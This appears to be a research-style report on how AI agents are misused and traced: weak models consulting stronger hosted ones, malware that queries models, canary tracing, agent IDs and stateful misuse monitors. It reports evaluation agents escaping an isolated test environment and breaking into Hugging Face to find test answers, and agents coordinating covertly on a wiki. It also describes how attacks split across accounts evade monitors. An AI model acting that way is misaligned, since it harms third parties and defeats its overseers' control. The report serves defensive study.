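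On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many subjects, Orchestrator answered 37.1% correctly and GPT-5 with search and code tools answered 35.1%. Averaged over this test and a second one, Orchestrator cost 9.2 cents per question and GPT-5 cost 30.2 cents. On a third test, which measures how well agents use software functions, Orchestrator called GPT-5 in only about 40% of its steps and still scored slightly higher than GPT-5 alone. At that rate, the bird agent would send 800 requests instead of 100, so the share of the work that a provider sees can vary widely between agents.

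Most of the improvement came from access to the other models. Orchestrator is a trained version of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, which scored 4.7% on Humanity's Last Exam with basic tools. When Su and colleagues also let the untrained model call the others, it reached 30.6%, at a cost of 27.6 cents per question. Training added another 6.5 points and cut the cost by two thirds. An operator who is spending someone else's money, for example through a stolen key, could therefore get most of the benefit without training anything. But the untrained model relied heavily on GPT-5, so more of the work would appear in the provider's logs.

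A more capable model is not necessarily better at running the loop. When GPT-5 had the same choice of models to call, its score fell to 21.2% because it kept delegating to the smaller GPT-5-mini.

In *Minions*, Narayan, Biderman and colleagues (2025) divided the work differently to answer questions about long financial, medical and scientific documents. The hosted model, GPT-4o, knew the question, but only a small model on the user's machine read the full document. In the simpler version, the two models exchanged messages until GPT-4o settled on an answer. This achieved 87% of the accuracy GPT-4o had when it read everything itself, at about a thirtieth of the cost. In the second version, GPT-4o wrote code that split the job into short, simple tasks for the local model. Accuracy rose to 97.9% of GPT-4o's own, at 18% of the cost. These costs exclude the local model, which the researchers treated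 as free.

In the simpler version, the results depended heavily on the choice of small model. With one 3-billion-parameter model the pair answered 51.8% of the questions correctly, and with another of the same size only 23.6%. The better version almost closed this gap, with scores of 66.2% and 67.6%, which suggests that a good scaffold can make up for much of what a small model lacks.

Minions also shows that a provider may never receive much of the material its model helps to analyse. GPT-4o could help to analyse a patient's records from the extracts that the local model sent back. This could help a hospital cut its bills, but it would be just as convenient for someone working through stolen files. Unlike the provider in the bird example, GPT-4o's provider would know exactly what the user wanted to find out.

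AI companies now recommend that their customers have a weaker model ask a stronger one for advice. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports that Haiku, its small model, scored 19.7% alone on a test of finding obscure information on the web and 41.2% with advice from the larger Opus. The pair did worse than the mid-sized Sonnet alone but cost 85% less per task. The advice is usually 400 to 700 tokens long. A provider that flagged every automated request for short advice as suspicious would mainly flag customers who want to save money.

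### Measuring what the pair adds

*Uplift* is how much more a person or agent can do with an AI system than without it. For two models working together, we can define *joint uplift* as the pair's success rate minus the better of the two rates that the models reach alone under their normal safeguards:

joint uplift = pair's rate − max(weaker model's rate, stronger model's rate)

A hosted model's safeguards matter because they may make it refuse a harmful task it is capable of doing. If it refuses every time, its success rate on that task is zero.

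By this measure, the harmless systems gain little or nothing. Orchestrator beat GPT-5 by 2 points on Humanity's Last Exam, and the better version of Minions was 1.5 points less accurate than GPT-4o alone. The stronger model is unlikely to refuse such questions, so its score is already high, and the main benefit of pairing it with a weaker model is lower cost.

Harmful tasks could be different, because a weaker model that complies with harmful requests might get the skill it lacks from a stronger one. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) seem to have introduced the idea that people could misuse two models together when neither would suffice alone, in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They measured a joint uplift of about 40 points on one harmful coding task and expected a weak agent that repeatedly calls a strong model to enable further misuse.

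Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested a weaker agent that draws on a stronger model while developing a monitor for misuse spread over many accounts. On ten hard hacking exercises of the kind set in security competitions, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved none by itself. It solved 36.7 to 40% when it supervised copies of OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.2, which were not given the full task.

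Brown and colleagues do not report GPT-5.2's score alone on the ten, and this result is an uplift of nearly 40 points only if that score was also zero. On a separate set of 12 exercises, GPT-5.2 succeeded 44.4% of the time alone, and the best pairing of the same two models succeeded 63.9% of the time, a joint uplift of 19.5 points.

| Test | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | Pair | Joint uplift |
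|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues, Humanity's Last Exam | 4.7% (before training) | 35.1% | 37.1% | 2.0 points |
| Narayan and colleagues, questions on long documents | 44.4% | 72.4% | 70.9% | −1.5 points |
| Brown and colleagues, 12 exercises | 0% | 44.4% | 63.9% | 19.5 points |
| Brown and colleagues, 10 exercises | 0% | Not given | 36.7–40% | Unknown |

The 19.5-point gain is based on only 36 runs in each condition, of which the pair succeeded in 23 and GPT-5.2 alone in 16. The result also depends on how the models work together. Two other ways of pairing them did worse than GPT-5.2 alone, at 41.7% and 27.8%. The best pairing worked within a single session, where the tested monitor almost always detected it. The researchers have therefore not shown that a pair can gain 19.5 points and avoid detection.

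It is also unclear why the pair did better. GPT-5.2's 44.4% does not separate the exercises it refused from those it tried and failed. If most of the failures were refusals, the pair mainly got around a safeguard. If GPT-5.2 mostly made mistakes, the pair may have done better because it worked in smaller steps, which could help a legitimate security tester just as much. A fair test of the second explanation would give GPT-5.2 as many attempts alone as it had in the pair.

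Joint uplift also has a weakness as a general measure, because it can be positive even when the models don't work together. If one model solves half of a set of tasks and another solves the other half, an operator could solve them all by trying both models on each task, yet the formula would still give 50 points of uplift. This does not affect Brown and colleagues' result, because gpt-oss-120b solved nothing on its own.

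The result for a better open-weight model, GLM-5, may matter more in practice. GLM-5 solved 90% of the ten hard exercises alone. With GPT-5.2's help it solved 90% in one version and 100% in another, so the joint uplift was at most 10 points. An attacker with the hardware to run GLM-5 would have little reason to consult GPT-5.2 on tasks like these. Anthropic notes the same pattern in its harmless advisor product, where the benefit shrinks as the weaker model approaches the stronger one in ability. The arrangement is most useful to an attacker whose own model can manage an attack but can't carry out the hardest parts, provided that a hosted model will help with those parts.

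The width of that range will keep changing. GPT-5.2 is no longer close to the best hosted model, and newer hosted models can do harder tasks than any in this test. The exercises also have a known solution and no defenders, so an agent that succeeds on them may not succeed against a company's network.

### Malware that queries a model

Attackers already use simpler programs that call a hosted model while they run. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described such malware as the start of a new phase of AI misuse. The best-known example is LAMEHUG, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL. In June 2025, Google found that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, was using it. The program was disguised as an image generator, but in the background it queried a language model through Hugging Face's API to get commands for stealing documents and data. Axios'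 *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that the attackers used it against Ukrainian organisations, and that Google considered this kind of malware fairly immature.

The LAMEHUG program on the victim's computer has no model of its own, so it is not really a weaker agent consulting a stronger one. This makes it easier to disrupt, because it gets no more commands if Hugging Face refuses its requests. An agent with its own model could continue, though less competently. The model LAMEHUG used was open-weight, but the attackers relied on a hosted copy, so a company could still refuse the requests.

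Two later examples use Google's Gemini. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes one of them, HONESTCUE, malware that requests code from Gemini and uses it to install more malware. Google had not linked it to any campaign and thought one person or a small group was experimenting.

PROMPTSPY, which runs on Android phones, comes closer to the loop in the bird example. According to Techzine's *Google*, it can read the screen, send that information to a model and receive instructions about where to tap or swipe. But here the hosted model makes the decisions, so it has to receive a description of the screen, and the provider could in principle see much of what was happening on the victim's phone.

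None of these three programs needs a person to approve each request, but they still depend on people. Somebody wrote each program, chose its victims or at least how it would spread, and collected the results. Axios notes that hackers could also give PROMPTSTEAL instructions through prompts.

### How much a person directs

People can be involved in an agent's work to very different degrees, but in the best-documented cases a person supervises. GTG-1002's operators approved each move into a more sensitive system, and Vapor Panda's operators gave ARTEX agents orders during the attack.

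A person can also start an agent and leave it to work. In the second quarter of 2026, Google's incident responders investigated an attacker, probably after money, who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and set up several agents there. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the operation took less than six hours from planning to completion and collected thousands of other parties' credentials. The agents managed the search for weaknesses and fixed problems without manual intervention, though somebody may have been watching them.

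Google evidently did not regard this as full autonomy. In the same report, published in September, it said it had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets. In November, Google described the first case it had identified, exploit_agent, which launched its attacks unattended. Earlier cases may have gone unnoticed. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, adds that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces.

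The exploit_agent server was connected to both hosted and local models. This setup is consistent with a weaker local model consulting stronger hosted ones, but also with a system that sends each job to whichever model is cheapest or available. The laboratory evidence that a weak model can usefully direct a stronger one in an attack is therefore better than the evidence that criminals are doing it.

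A provider may see the same requests whether or not anyone is supervising the agent. The bird agent would send the same 100 questions whether the volunteer was watching the screen or asleep. A very steady pace might suggest that nobody was intervening, but a supervised program can be just as steady.

An agent that nobody directs is still a projection. It would have to choose its own goals, or keep pursuing old ones after its operator had lost control of it, and keep finding computers to run on. Attackers have already used some of the necessary capabilities. The agents in the six-hour operation ran on the victim's cloud systems, and GTG-20006's agents modified and redeployed malware after security products had detected it, but people had set the goals in both cases. The intrusion at Hugging Face is harder to classify because no criminal operator was behind it, but the agent came from an evaluation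 that OpenAI was running, so an organisation could still intervene.

The first undirected agent might not require any advance in AI. If someone started an agent on a hijacked machine and then abandoned it or lost access to the machine, the agent could keep following its last instructions. It would probably lose access to its stronger model fairly soon, but the weaker model would keep running until the machine's owner found it, even if the person who started it were arrested.

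## Why is harm done by an AI agent hard to trace, and what could trace it?

When an agent does harm, the victim can see its actions and the provider of a hosted model can see the account behind it, but usually nothing in the evidence either of them has links the actions to the account.

Suppose an agent sends two million searches to a library's online catalogue one night, and the catalogue stops working for everyone else. The library's records show the time and wording of each search and the internet address it came from. If the agent uses a hosted model, the provider's logs contain the session in which the model planned those searches and show which account paid for it. But the searches don't include a session number, and the provider has no reason to suspect that a session about library books is harming anyone. The librarian could complain to the provider, but knowing only that some agent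 overloaded a catalogue last night would hardly help an employee find the right session among millions.

Chocron and colleagues argue that the usual ways of finding the person responsible all fall short. An internet address leads at best to a company that rents out servers. If the agent registered for a library card, the card contains no information about the operator's account with the AI company. Software can often recognise from timing and vocabulary that a visitor is an agent, but it can't identify which of a provider's customers is running it. Police can compel a provider to hand over records, but they first need to know which provider to approach and roughly which session to ask about. Watermarks, the hidden statistical patterns that some developers build into a model's output, show at most which model wrote a text, and many customers use the same model.

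This seems a little too pessimistic about internet addresses, since a single address led CrowdStrike to the files of the South Korean bank attacker. But the attacker had left the folders open, and investigators can't count on others to do the same.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how long the two halves of the evidence can remain unconnected even when nobody is hiding anything. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. The agents reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes the agents' actions as an unintended result of their attempts to solve the test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to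 Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

Hugging Face had plenty of evidence about the attack itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, mentions a log of more than 17,000 events, which the company used to reconstruct the timeline and work out which credentials the attacker had touched. A later reconstruction, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions. But on 16 July Hugging Face did not know which model had driven the agents, or whether it was hosted or open-weight, so it could not tell whether there was a provider to ask.

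The company also had trouble analysing its log when it investigated the attack on it. It first tried hosted models, but the providers' safeguards, which were meant to stop attackers, blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines.

OpenAI should have been in a much better position. It was both the provider and the operator, so it had records of the agents' work that a provider would not normally have. But as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out, OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. The technical report gives the sequence:

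- **11 to 13 July:** The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken in.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems. Nothing about the alert suggested a link to Hugging Face.
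- **20 July:** OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials because of its own incident.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) concludes that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. OpenAI's report is slightly more cautious. According to the report, the matching credentials raised the possibility that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face then strengthened the case by reporting that it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its investigation. Hugging Face's evidence therefore contained a clue to OpenAI, but the name of an internal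 server is of little use to someone who doesn't already know which company the server belongs to.

Luck helped OpenAI connect the activity on its systems to the attack on Hugging Face. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, which is true of the activity on its own systems. But according to the later technical report, the alert of 19 July concerned separate actions that played no part in the attack. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection.

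SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes Hugging Face's disclosure as the victim's view, which left a gap that OpenAI later filled. If the operator were a criminal, they would not want to fill that gap, and the model's provider would have only the text that the operator's scaffold had sent.

### When the account belongs to someone else

Even if an investigator finds the right session, the account may belong to someone who had nothing to do with the attack. Anthropic reports that GTG-50014, a group of suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, stole AI API keys during several intrusions and used one of them for roughly three weeks. In that time the group broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued an attack on a non-profit organisation. Tracing those attacks to the account would have led to the victim whose key was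 stolen.

The content of the sessions may reveal more about the user than the account does. One of the operators also spent those weeks developing an online shop for stolen payment cards, which posed as a site of the French national police. The key's owner would have had no obvious reason to build such a shop, so an employee who read the sessions could have suspected an intruder, but would not have learned the intruder's name.

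A French-speaking activist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. The activist's requests were mixed with those of the keys' legitimate owners. One account's log can therefore contain requests from two people, and a provider that suspends the account interrupts both.

Customers can also be wrong about which model they use. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, sold cheap access to what it said was Claude but sent its customers' requests to a different model. It also stole the customers' Anthropic credentials and sold them to other resellers. A customer could honestly tell the police that Claude had answered a request that Anthropic never received.

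Even an account that hasn't been stolen can be traced to a real person only if the provider knows who opened it, which depends partly on whether the law requires providers to verify their customers.

### What an attack's sophistication reveals

Investigators could once rule out most amateurs if an attack required rare skills and a lot of labour. As Anthropic argues, AI has made that inference unreliable.

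Anthropic's report describes a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, that used Claude to look for unknown weaknesses in security products. The group targeted about fifty organisations, and one of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible discoveries in a month. Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates, though an investigator who saw only the results might have guessed that a well-staffed government agency was responsible. The two students were not novices, since they were studying computing and one had been an intern at a security company. Anthropic also treats the operation as espionage, and the students' involvement does not rule out state backing. The case therefore supports only the claim that impressive work no longer requires a large team of experienced specialists.

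An agent's sophistication may still help identify the model behind it. Delangue wrote that Hugging Face had suspected a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most capable models, because the agent was so sophisticated, and the suspicion was correct. But if a customer of such a company had run the agent, it might have looked equally sophisticated, and the same reasoning would have identified the company but not the customer. Sophistication will also become a weaker clue whenever open-weight models catch up with the hosted models that investigators have in mind.

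### Placing a signal where the agent will read it

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the two halves of the evidence. An agent that uses a hosted model sends much of what it reads to the model's provider. If someone puts a distinctive signal, called a *canary*, in something the agent will read, the provider can later search its logs for the canary.

The protocol involves the agent, its operator, the provider, the victim and an *authority*, which investigates on the victim's behalf. In the library example, it would work roughly like this:

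1. The authority works out which catalogue pages the agent is likely to read. It draws some canaries at random from a longer list, keeps the choice secret and places them on those pages.
2. When the agent reads a page, the authority records the time. It then asks each participating provider to search a short period around that moment, long enough to allow for delays and for clocks that disagree.
3. Each provider checks every session that was active in this window and counts how many of the chosen canaries appear in the text sent to the model.
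4. The provider ranks the sessions that contain enough of them and looks up the accounts behind them. It can warn, slow down or suspend an account itself, or give the result to the authority for further investigation or legal proceedings.

The provider runs the search internally, so the authority does not see unrelated customers' sessions. The authority also does not need to know in advance which provider the agent uses, as long as that provider takes part.

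The simplest canary is a piece of exact text, which Chocron and colleagues call a *lexical* canary. The librarian could add a catalogue entry for a book that doesn't exist, with a long random reference number. No other session should contain that number, so a single match would be strong evidence. Any long enough passage works if it is unique within the window, so a victim might find one in its own records after an attack, such as an error message with a unique reference that only the agent received. The stolen credentials at Hugging Face worked rather like an accidental canary, since the same distinctive text appeared in both companies' evidence.

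Exact text may not survive, however, because many agents summarise a page before passing it on, and a phone agent may mishear a reference number. A *semantic* canary can survive such changes because it is a feature of the content's meaning, style or structure. It might be a caller's anger on a phone line, or the general character of a hobby club's page on a website. The provider needs a trained classifier to recognise these features. Many innocent sessions also involve angry callers, so the authority has to use several canaries and look for an unusual combination.

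### How well canaries worked in tests

The researchers tested the protocol in three settings:

- **Conversations:** They generated 200,000 artificial conversations with an AI assistant and used a language model to rewrite some of the human's messages so that they showed chosen writing habits.
- **Web pages:** They added canaries to pages from a sample of 10,000 taken from a public archive of the web, and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked pages.
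- **Hacking exercises:** They gave an agent built on a small open-weight model 15 websites with deliberate weaknesses and hid canaries in what the sites sent back.

Lexical canaries worked almost perfectly when the operator did not interfere. The search found every reference code in the conversations and every random code in the hacking exercises. On web pages, the difficulty was getting the canary into the model's input. When a language model first extracted a page's content, the eight best of 30 canary types remained in the extracted text more than 60% of the time. The other 22 presumably remained less often, so the authority has to choose carefully where to put a canary.

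Semantic canaries produced many more errors. The table gives the share of marked sessions that the search found and the share of unmarked sessions that it wrongly matched. The last column gives the number of wrong matches expected at that second rate in a hypothetical window of 50,000 innocent sessions.

| Setting | Canaries required | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions matched | False matches in 50,000 |
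|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 750 |
| Conversations, stricter | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 100 |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 5,300 |
| Web pages, stricter | 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.23% | 115 |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 1,800 |
| Hacking exercises, stricter | 7 of 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% | 900 |

Even at the stricter settings, a provider would have to check about a hundred innocent sessions for every guilty one, or several hundred in the hacking exercises. The ranking should help, because the marked session will often contain more canaries than the innocent ones. Still, a match is a reason to look more closely at an account, but not nearly enough to accuse its owner.

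Some of the detection rates may also be too high. In the web and hacking tests, the marked texts were longer than the unmarked ones, so the classifier had more material to match. The researchers did not compare texts of equal length. For the hacking exercises, they chose the classifier's sensitivity after seeing how each option performed, and they measured false matches on only 150 unmarked sessions. None of the tests used a provider's real logs, which would be far more varied.

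An operator who deliberately alters what the agent reads can lower the detection rate, by an amount that varied widely between the three settings. Such alterations also tended to make the agent worse at its task, which the researchers regard as the protocol's main defence. But they measured much of this drop in performance at different settings from the detection rates above, so the experiments don't establish how much performance an operator would lose for a given chance of avoiding detection.

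### How many innocent sessions would match?

A simple calculation shows why the number of canaries matters so much. Suppose 50,000 innocent sessions are active in the window, each canary matches a random session one time in ten, and the provider reports only sessions that contain all of them. If the canaries are independent, meaning that the presence of one makes the others no more or less likely, the expected number of false matches is

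false matches = number of sessions × (chance of one match)^(number of canaries)

With three canaries, this gives 50,000 × 0.1³ = 50 false matches. With six, it gives 50,000 × 0.1⁶ = 0.05, or about one false match in every twenty searches, so the list of suspects would usually be a single name.

The provider will also miss the responsible session more often if it requires all six canaries. If it recognises each canary 90% of the time, it will find all six in only about 53% of cases. If it accepts any five of the six, it will find the session about 89% of the time, but the expected number of false matches rises from 0.05 to about 2.75. That may well be worthwhile, since an employee can check three sessions quite quickly.

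The bigger problem is that real features tend to occur together. A website that looks like a photo gallery is more likely to look like an artist's portfolio. Suppose the first canary still matches one session in ten, but each further canary matches half of the sessions that contain all the previous ones. Three canaries would then give 1,250 false matches, compared with 50 if the canaries were independent, and six would give about 156, compared with 0.05. If all six always appeared together, the other five would rule out none of the first one's 5,000 false matches.

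Chocron and colleagues' results suggest that their canaries are far from independent, and the researchers do not assume independence. In the hacking exercises, an unmarked session matched an average of 6.3 of the 28 possible canaries, or 22.5%. If the matches were independent, a random set of seven would all appear in about 0.003% of unmarked sessions, or one or two in 50,000. The measured rate was 1.8%, or 900 in 50,000. The test design probably explains part of the difference, since the unmarked sessions all involved the same 15 websites and must have resembled one another. A provider's ordinary traffic would be more diverse. Still, the gap is so large that multiplying the individual rates would not reliably estimate the risk of a false accusation. The provider would have to measure how often the chosen combination appears in its own traffic.

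The result also depends on how many sessions the window contains. A large provider could have a million sessions active at once, and a false match rate of 0.2% would produce 2,000 suspects. More precise timing reduces this number. If the agent returns on another night, the authority can also plant new canaries and look for accounts that match both times. However, an innocent account that often handles similar material might also match twice.

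### What the protocol depends on

The hardest assumption to meet is that somebody can put content where the agent will read it. This is easy if the agent accepts incoming messages, as a scam agent must to get replies from victims. It is harder if the agent chooses its own targets, because the authority has to predict where the agent will go next. An agent that works through an organisation's computers in order is fairly predictable, while one that attacks once and never returns may not be. If the prediction is wrong, the search finds nothing, but it doesn't lead to a false accusation.

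The authority also needs time to prepare, because someone has to notice the agent, recognise that it is an agent, and design and place the canaries before it finishes. Hugging Face's attackers went from running code on a single machine to controlling several clusters of machines in under 13 hours, over a weekend. A company could place canaries on its systems in advance, but harmless agents would then read them too.

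The protocol also assumes that the provider hosts the agent's model, records what the model receives and searches those records honestly. It doesn't work for a model that operators run on their own hardware. It may also have trouble when a weaker agent consults a stronger model, because a canary on a web page would reach the stronger model's provider only if the weaker agent's question happened to include it. Chocron and colleagues did not test this arrangement, so their detection rates probably don't apply to it.

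Even a successful search identifies only an account, which may belong to someone whose key was stolen. If the operator spread the work over several accounts, the search finds only those that handled the marked content, and the provider has to link them to the rest separately.

Governments or companies could also misuse such searches. An official could put a canary on a dissident website and ask which accounts' agents had visited it. The researchers want only authorised parties to be able to request a search, and they want providers to record each request and review the results before anyone acts on them. These rules would help only where the authority itself is trustworthy.

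### Identifiers that agents carry

A canary helps identify an agent that carries no label, but agents could also be given labels. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each *instance* of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it. The ID would contain a unique identifier and other information, such as the company running the system, the system's safety tests or its earlier incidents. The paper compares this ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that aircraft's history as well as facts about its model.

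Existing credentials don't identify individual agents across services. An API key identifies a user or device to one service, but other services can't use it to recognise the same agent. A user account separates one customer's activity from another's, but doesn't separate two agents that the same customer runs. If each agent had an ID, the librarian could look up who was running the one that overloaded the catalogue and ask them to stop it. If an agent started other agents, their IDs could also point back to the first one, so an investigator could trace the whole group to its origin.

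An ID is useful only if other people can check it. An attacker might alter a genuine ID on its way to the recipient, invent a false one, or attach somebody else's to their own agent. Chan and colleagues suggest that existing technology could deal with much of this, such as encrypted connections and digital signatures, which let a recipient verify who issued an ID. The recipient still has to decide whether to trust the issuer, because a signature doesn't prove that the issuer is honest.

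Names that agents choose for themselves can be faked. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes agents that spent about two months exchanging tips on a largely dormant programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found that roughly half of the agents' accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. The names turned out to be a good clue, but anyone could have registered them, including someone who wanted to embarrass OpenAI. The researchers also noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI had looked at the site, which is harder to fake but still circumstantial evidence. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it.

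Voluntary IDs would be most useful for accidents, because the operator would want to know that something has gone wrong. They would still miss some accidents. For example, OpenAI did not intend its evaluation agents to reach the internet, so it might well not have given them an ID to show to outside websites. Criminals would leave the ID off. Chan and colleagues advise websites against refusing every agent without an ID. They recommend limited experiments, especially where agents can move money or contact people, and suggest that a financial service might let in an agent without an ID but limit how often it can make requests.

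A voluntary ID depends on the operator or the company running the system, and lets the victim identify the agent immediately. A canary search can work without the operator's consent, but requires an authority, some preparation and help from the right provider. An ID that includes the user's identity could reveal it to every website the agent visits, which would affect many people who have done nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues suggest that it may be appropriate to include a user's identity only when the stakes are high, and to show it only to government authorities.

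### Are human attackers any easier to trace?

Harm done by an AI agent can be harder to trace than harm done by a person, although human criminals also rent servers, steal accounts and use false names. Chocron and colleagues accept that people routinely avoid identification, but they argue that a person acting online tends to leave traces through registrations, messages and habits, so staying anonymous takes effort. An agent can act without leaving such traces unless somebody gives it an identity. Agents change the number and speed of cases even more. They can attack at a pace no person could match, and one scam agent could hold hundreds of conversations at once.

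The first half of this argument seems overstated. Somebody still has to set up the agent, pay for its model and collect the results, and they can make mistakes along the way. The person behind the South Korean bank attacks, for example, apparently asked an AI model to write a résumé. An agent that uses a hosted model may leave a fuller record than a human hacker would, because the provider can log each of its requests.

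The number of attacks is a stronger reason why the harm is hard to trace. Vapor Panda made more than 200 attacks in 11 days. One investigator who spent a week tracing each attack separately would need almost four years. The work would go much faster if someone realised that all the attacks came from the same ARTEX controller, since tracing one would then help to explain the rest. But the victims are spread over many countries, and each sees only its own part of the campaign.

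## Can a provider recognise one operation spread across many accounts?

A provider that receives all of a campaign's requests is better placed than the victims, but only if it can work out which of its millions of sessions belong together.

A standard monitor can't recognise an operation spread across many accounts, because it scores each session separately. Some harm isn't visible in any single session. Brown and colleagues did find that their standard monitor caught essentially every attack that stayed within one session, at a false positive rate of 5%.

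Anthropic's September 2026 report describes such a case. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play many of the people on them, while advertising the apps as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 invented personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real people. Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-playing or companion app, and Anthropic says that no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. To recognise the fraud, someone had to know how the studio advertised the apps and that thousands of these conversations belonged to it.

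Hacking can be just as hard to detect when it is split up. When Brown and colleagues spread hacking exercises over many accounts, the standard monitor caught the attacks about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

### Does it help to read more?

In the simplest version of the problem, a user splits a harmful goal into several innocuous requests within one conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests whether monitors do better on such conversations if they read everything up to the current message. The benchmark has about 6,200 artificial transcripts of people using AI agents. In the part with split goals, each goal is divided into three to thirteen pieces, typically seven.

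The researchers measured how well each monitor separated harmful conversations from harmless ones. The score is the chance that the monitor rates a random harmful conversation as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nine language models served as monitors in both versions of the test, and all nine scored higher when they saw the whole conversation so far (0.941 to 0.968) than when they saw only the agent's latest message (0.863 to 0.935).

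The two versions also answered slightly different questions, since one rated the agent's action and the other rated the intent behind the conversation. But Pramod and colleagues included a third version that read the whole conversation and rated only the latest action. It also beat the single-message version on all nine models, so the extra history seems to help.

The version that rated the whole conversation often raised the alarm too soon. For each harmful transcript, the researchers marked a window from the agent's first harmful step to the completion of the goal. When Google's Gemma 4 rated whole conversations, its first alarm fell inside the window in 15% of harmful conversations, compared with 35% when it saw single messages. Most of the mistimed alarms came early, often at preparatory steps that caused no harm themselves. Gemma 4 reached 46% when it read the whole conversation but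 judged only the latest action.

Rating the whole conversation made all nine models do worse on *prompt injection*, in which an outsider hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. Gemma 4 fell from 0.921 to 0.521, barely better than guessing. Every transcript in this part contained a malicious instruction, but in the harmless ones the agent ignored it. A monitor that rated everything reacted to the instruction in both cases. When Gemma 4 judged only the agent's latest action, with the rest as background, it scored 0.985.

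These tests cover single conversations, and one model wrote all the agents' replies, so they provide little direct evidence about operations that use many accounts. Pramod and colleagues argue by the same reasoning that if someone gives each piece of a job to a different agent, a monitor that reads each agent's session separately is as badly placed to recognise the job as one that reads single messages.

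### How a stateful monitor works

A provider can't have a monitor read everything. Even in a single conversation of 100 equally long messages, a monitor that rereads the whole history at each message reads the equivalent of 5,050 messages instead of 100. Doing this across millions of sessions would take far too much compute.

Brown and colleagues' stateful monitor instead groups similar requests as they arrive and reads closely only when a group looks suspicious. It handles each request in five steps:

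1. A standard monitor scores the request, together with the conversation so far, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).
2. Another model turns the same text into a *vector*, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. The system compares the vector with the centre of each existing *cluster*, a group of similar earlier requests from any account. It adds the request to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if no cluster is close enough.
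4. The cluster keeps a list of its suspicious entries, sorted by score and without duplicates.
5. If the list contains enough evidence, or the new request looks fairly suspicious by itself, a language model reads the request alongside the cluster's most suspicious entries. It then allows or refuses the request.

The formula for the third step is

j* = arg max ⟨eₜ, cⱼ⟩, over all clusters j from 1 to Mₜ

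Here eₜ is the vector of the request arriving at time t, cⱼ is the centre of cluster j, and Mₜ is the number of clusters at that moment. The angle brackets mean that the system multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the results. The system then picks the cluster j* with the largest total.

For example, suppose vectors have only two numbers, a request has the vector (0.8, 0.6), and two clusters have centres at (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 0.8 for the first cluster and 0.96 for the second, so the second is closer. If the system requires a total of at least 0.9, the request joins the second cluster, whose centre moves slightly towards the request. If only the first cluster existed, the request would start a new cluster.

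In the fourth step, the system combines weak signals by adding up the highest few scores in the cluster and comparing the sum with a threshold. Suppose it counts the top five scores and the threshold is 1.8. Five requests that scored 0.4 each would total 2, which is enough for a review, although a standard monitor might ignore each one. The system also requires a minimum number of entries above a certain score, so one or two alarming requests can't make a whole cluster look suspicious.

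The language model in the last step has instructions to treat similar evidence from several sessions as stronger than repetition within one session, because a person who asks the same odd question five times may just be stuck.

Brown and colleagues give the cost of handling one request as

Tₜ = O(1) + O(d·Mₜ + Mₜ log Mₜ) + qₜ·C

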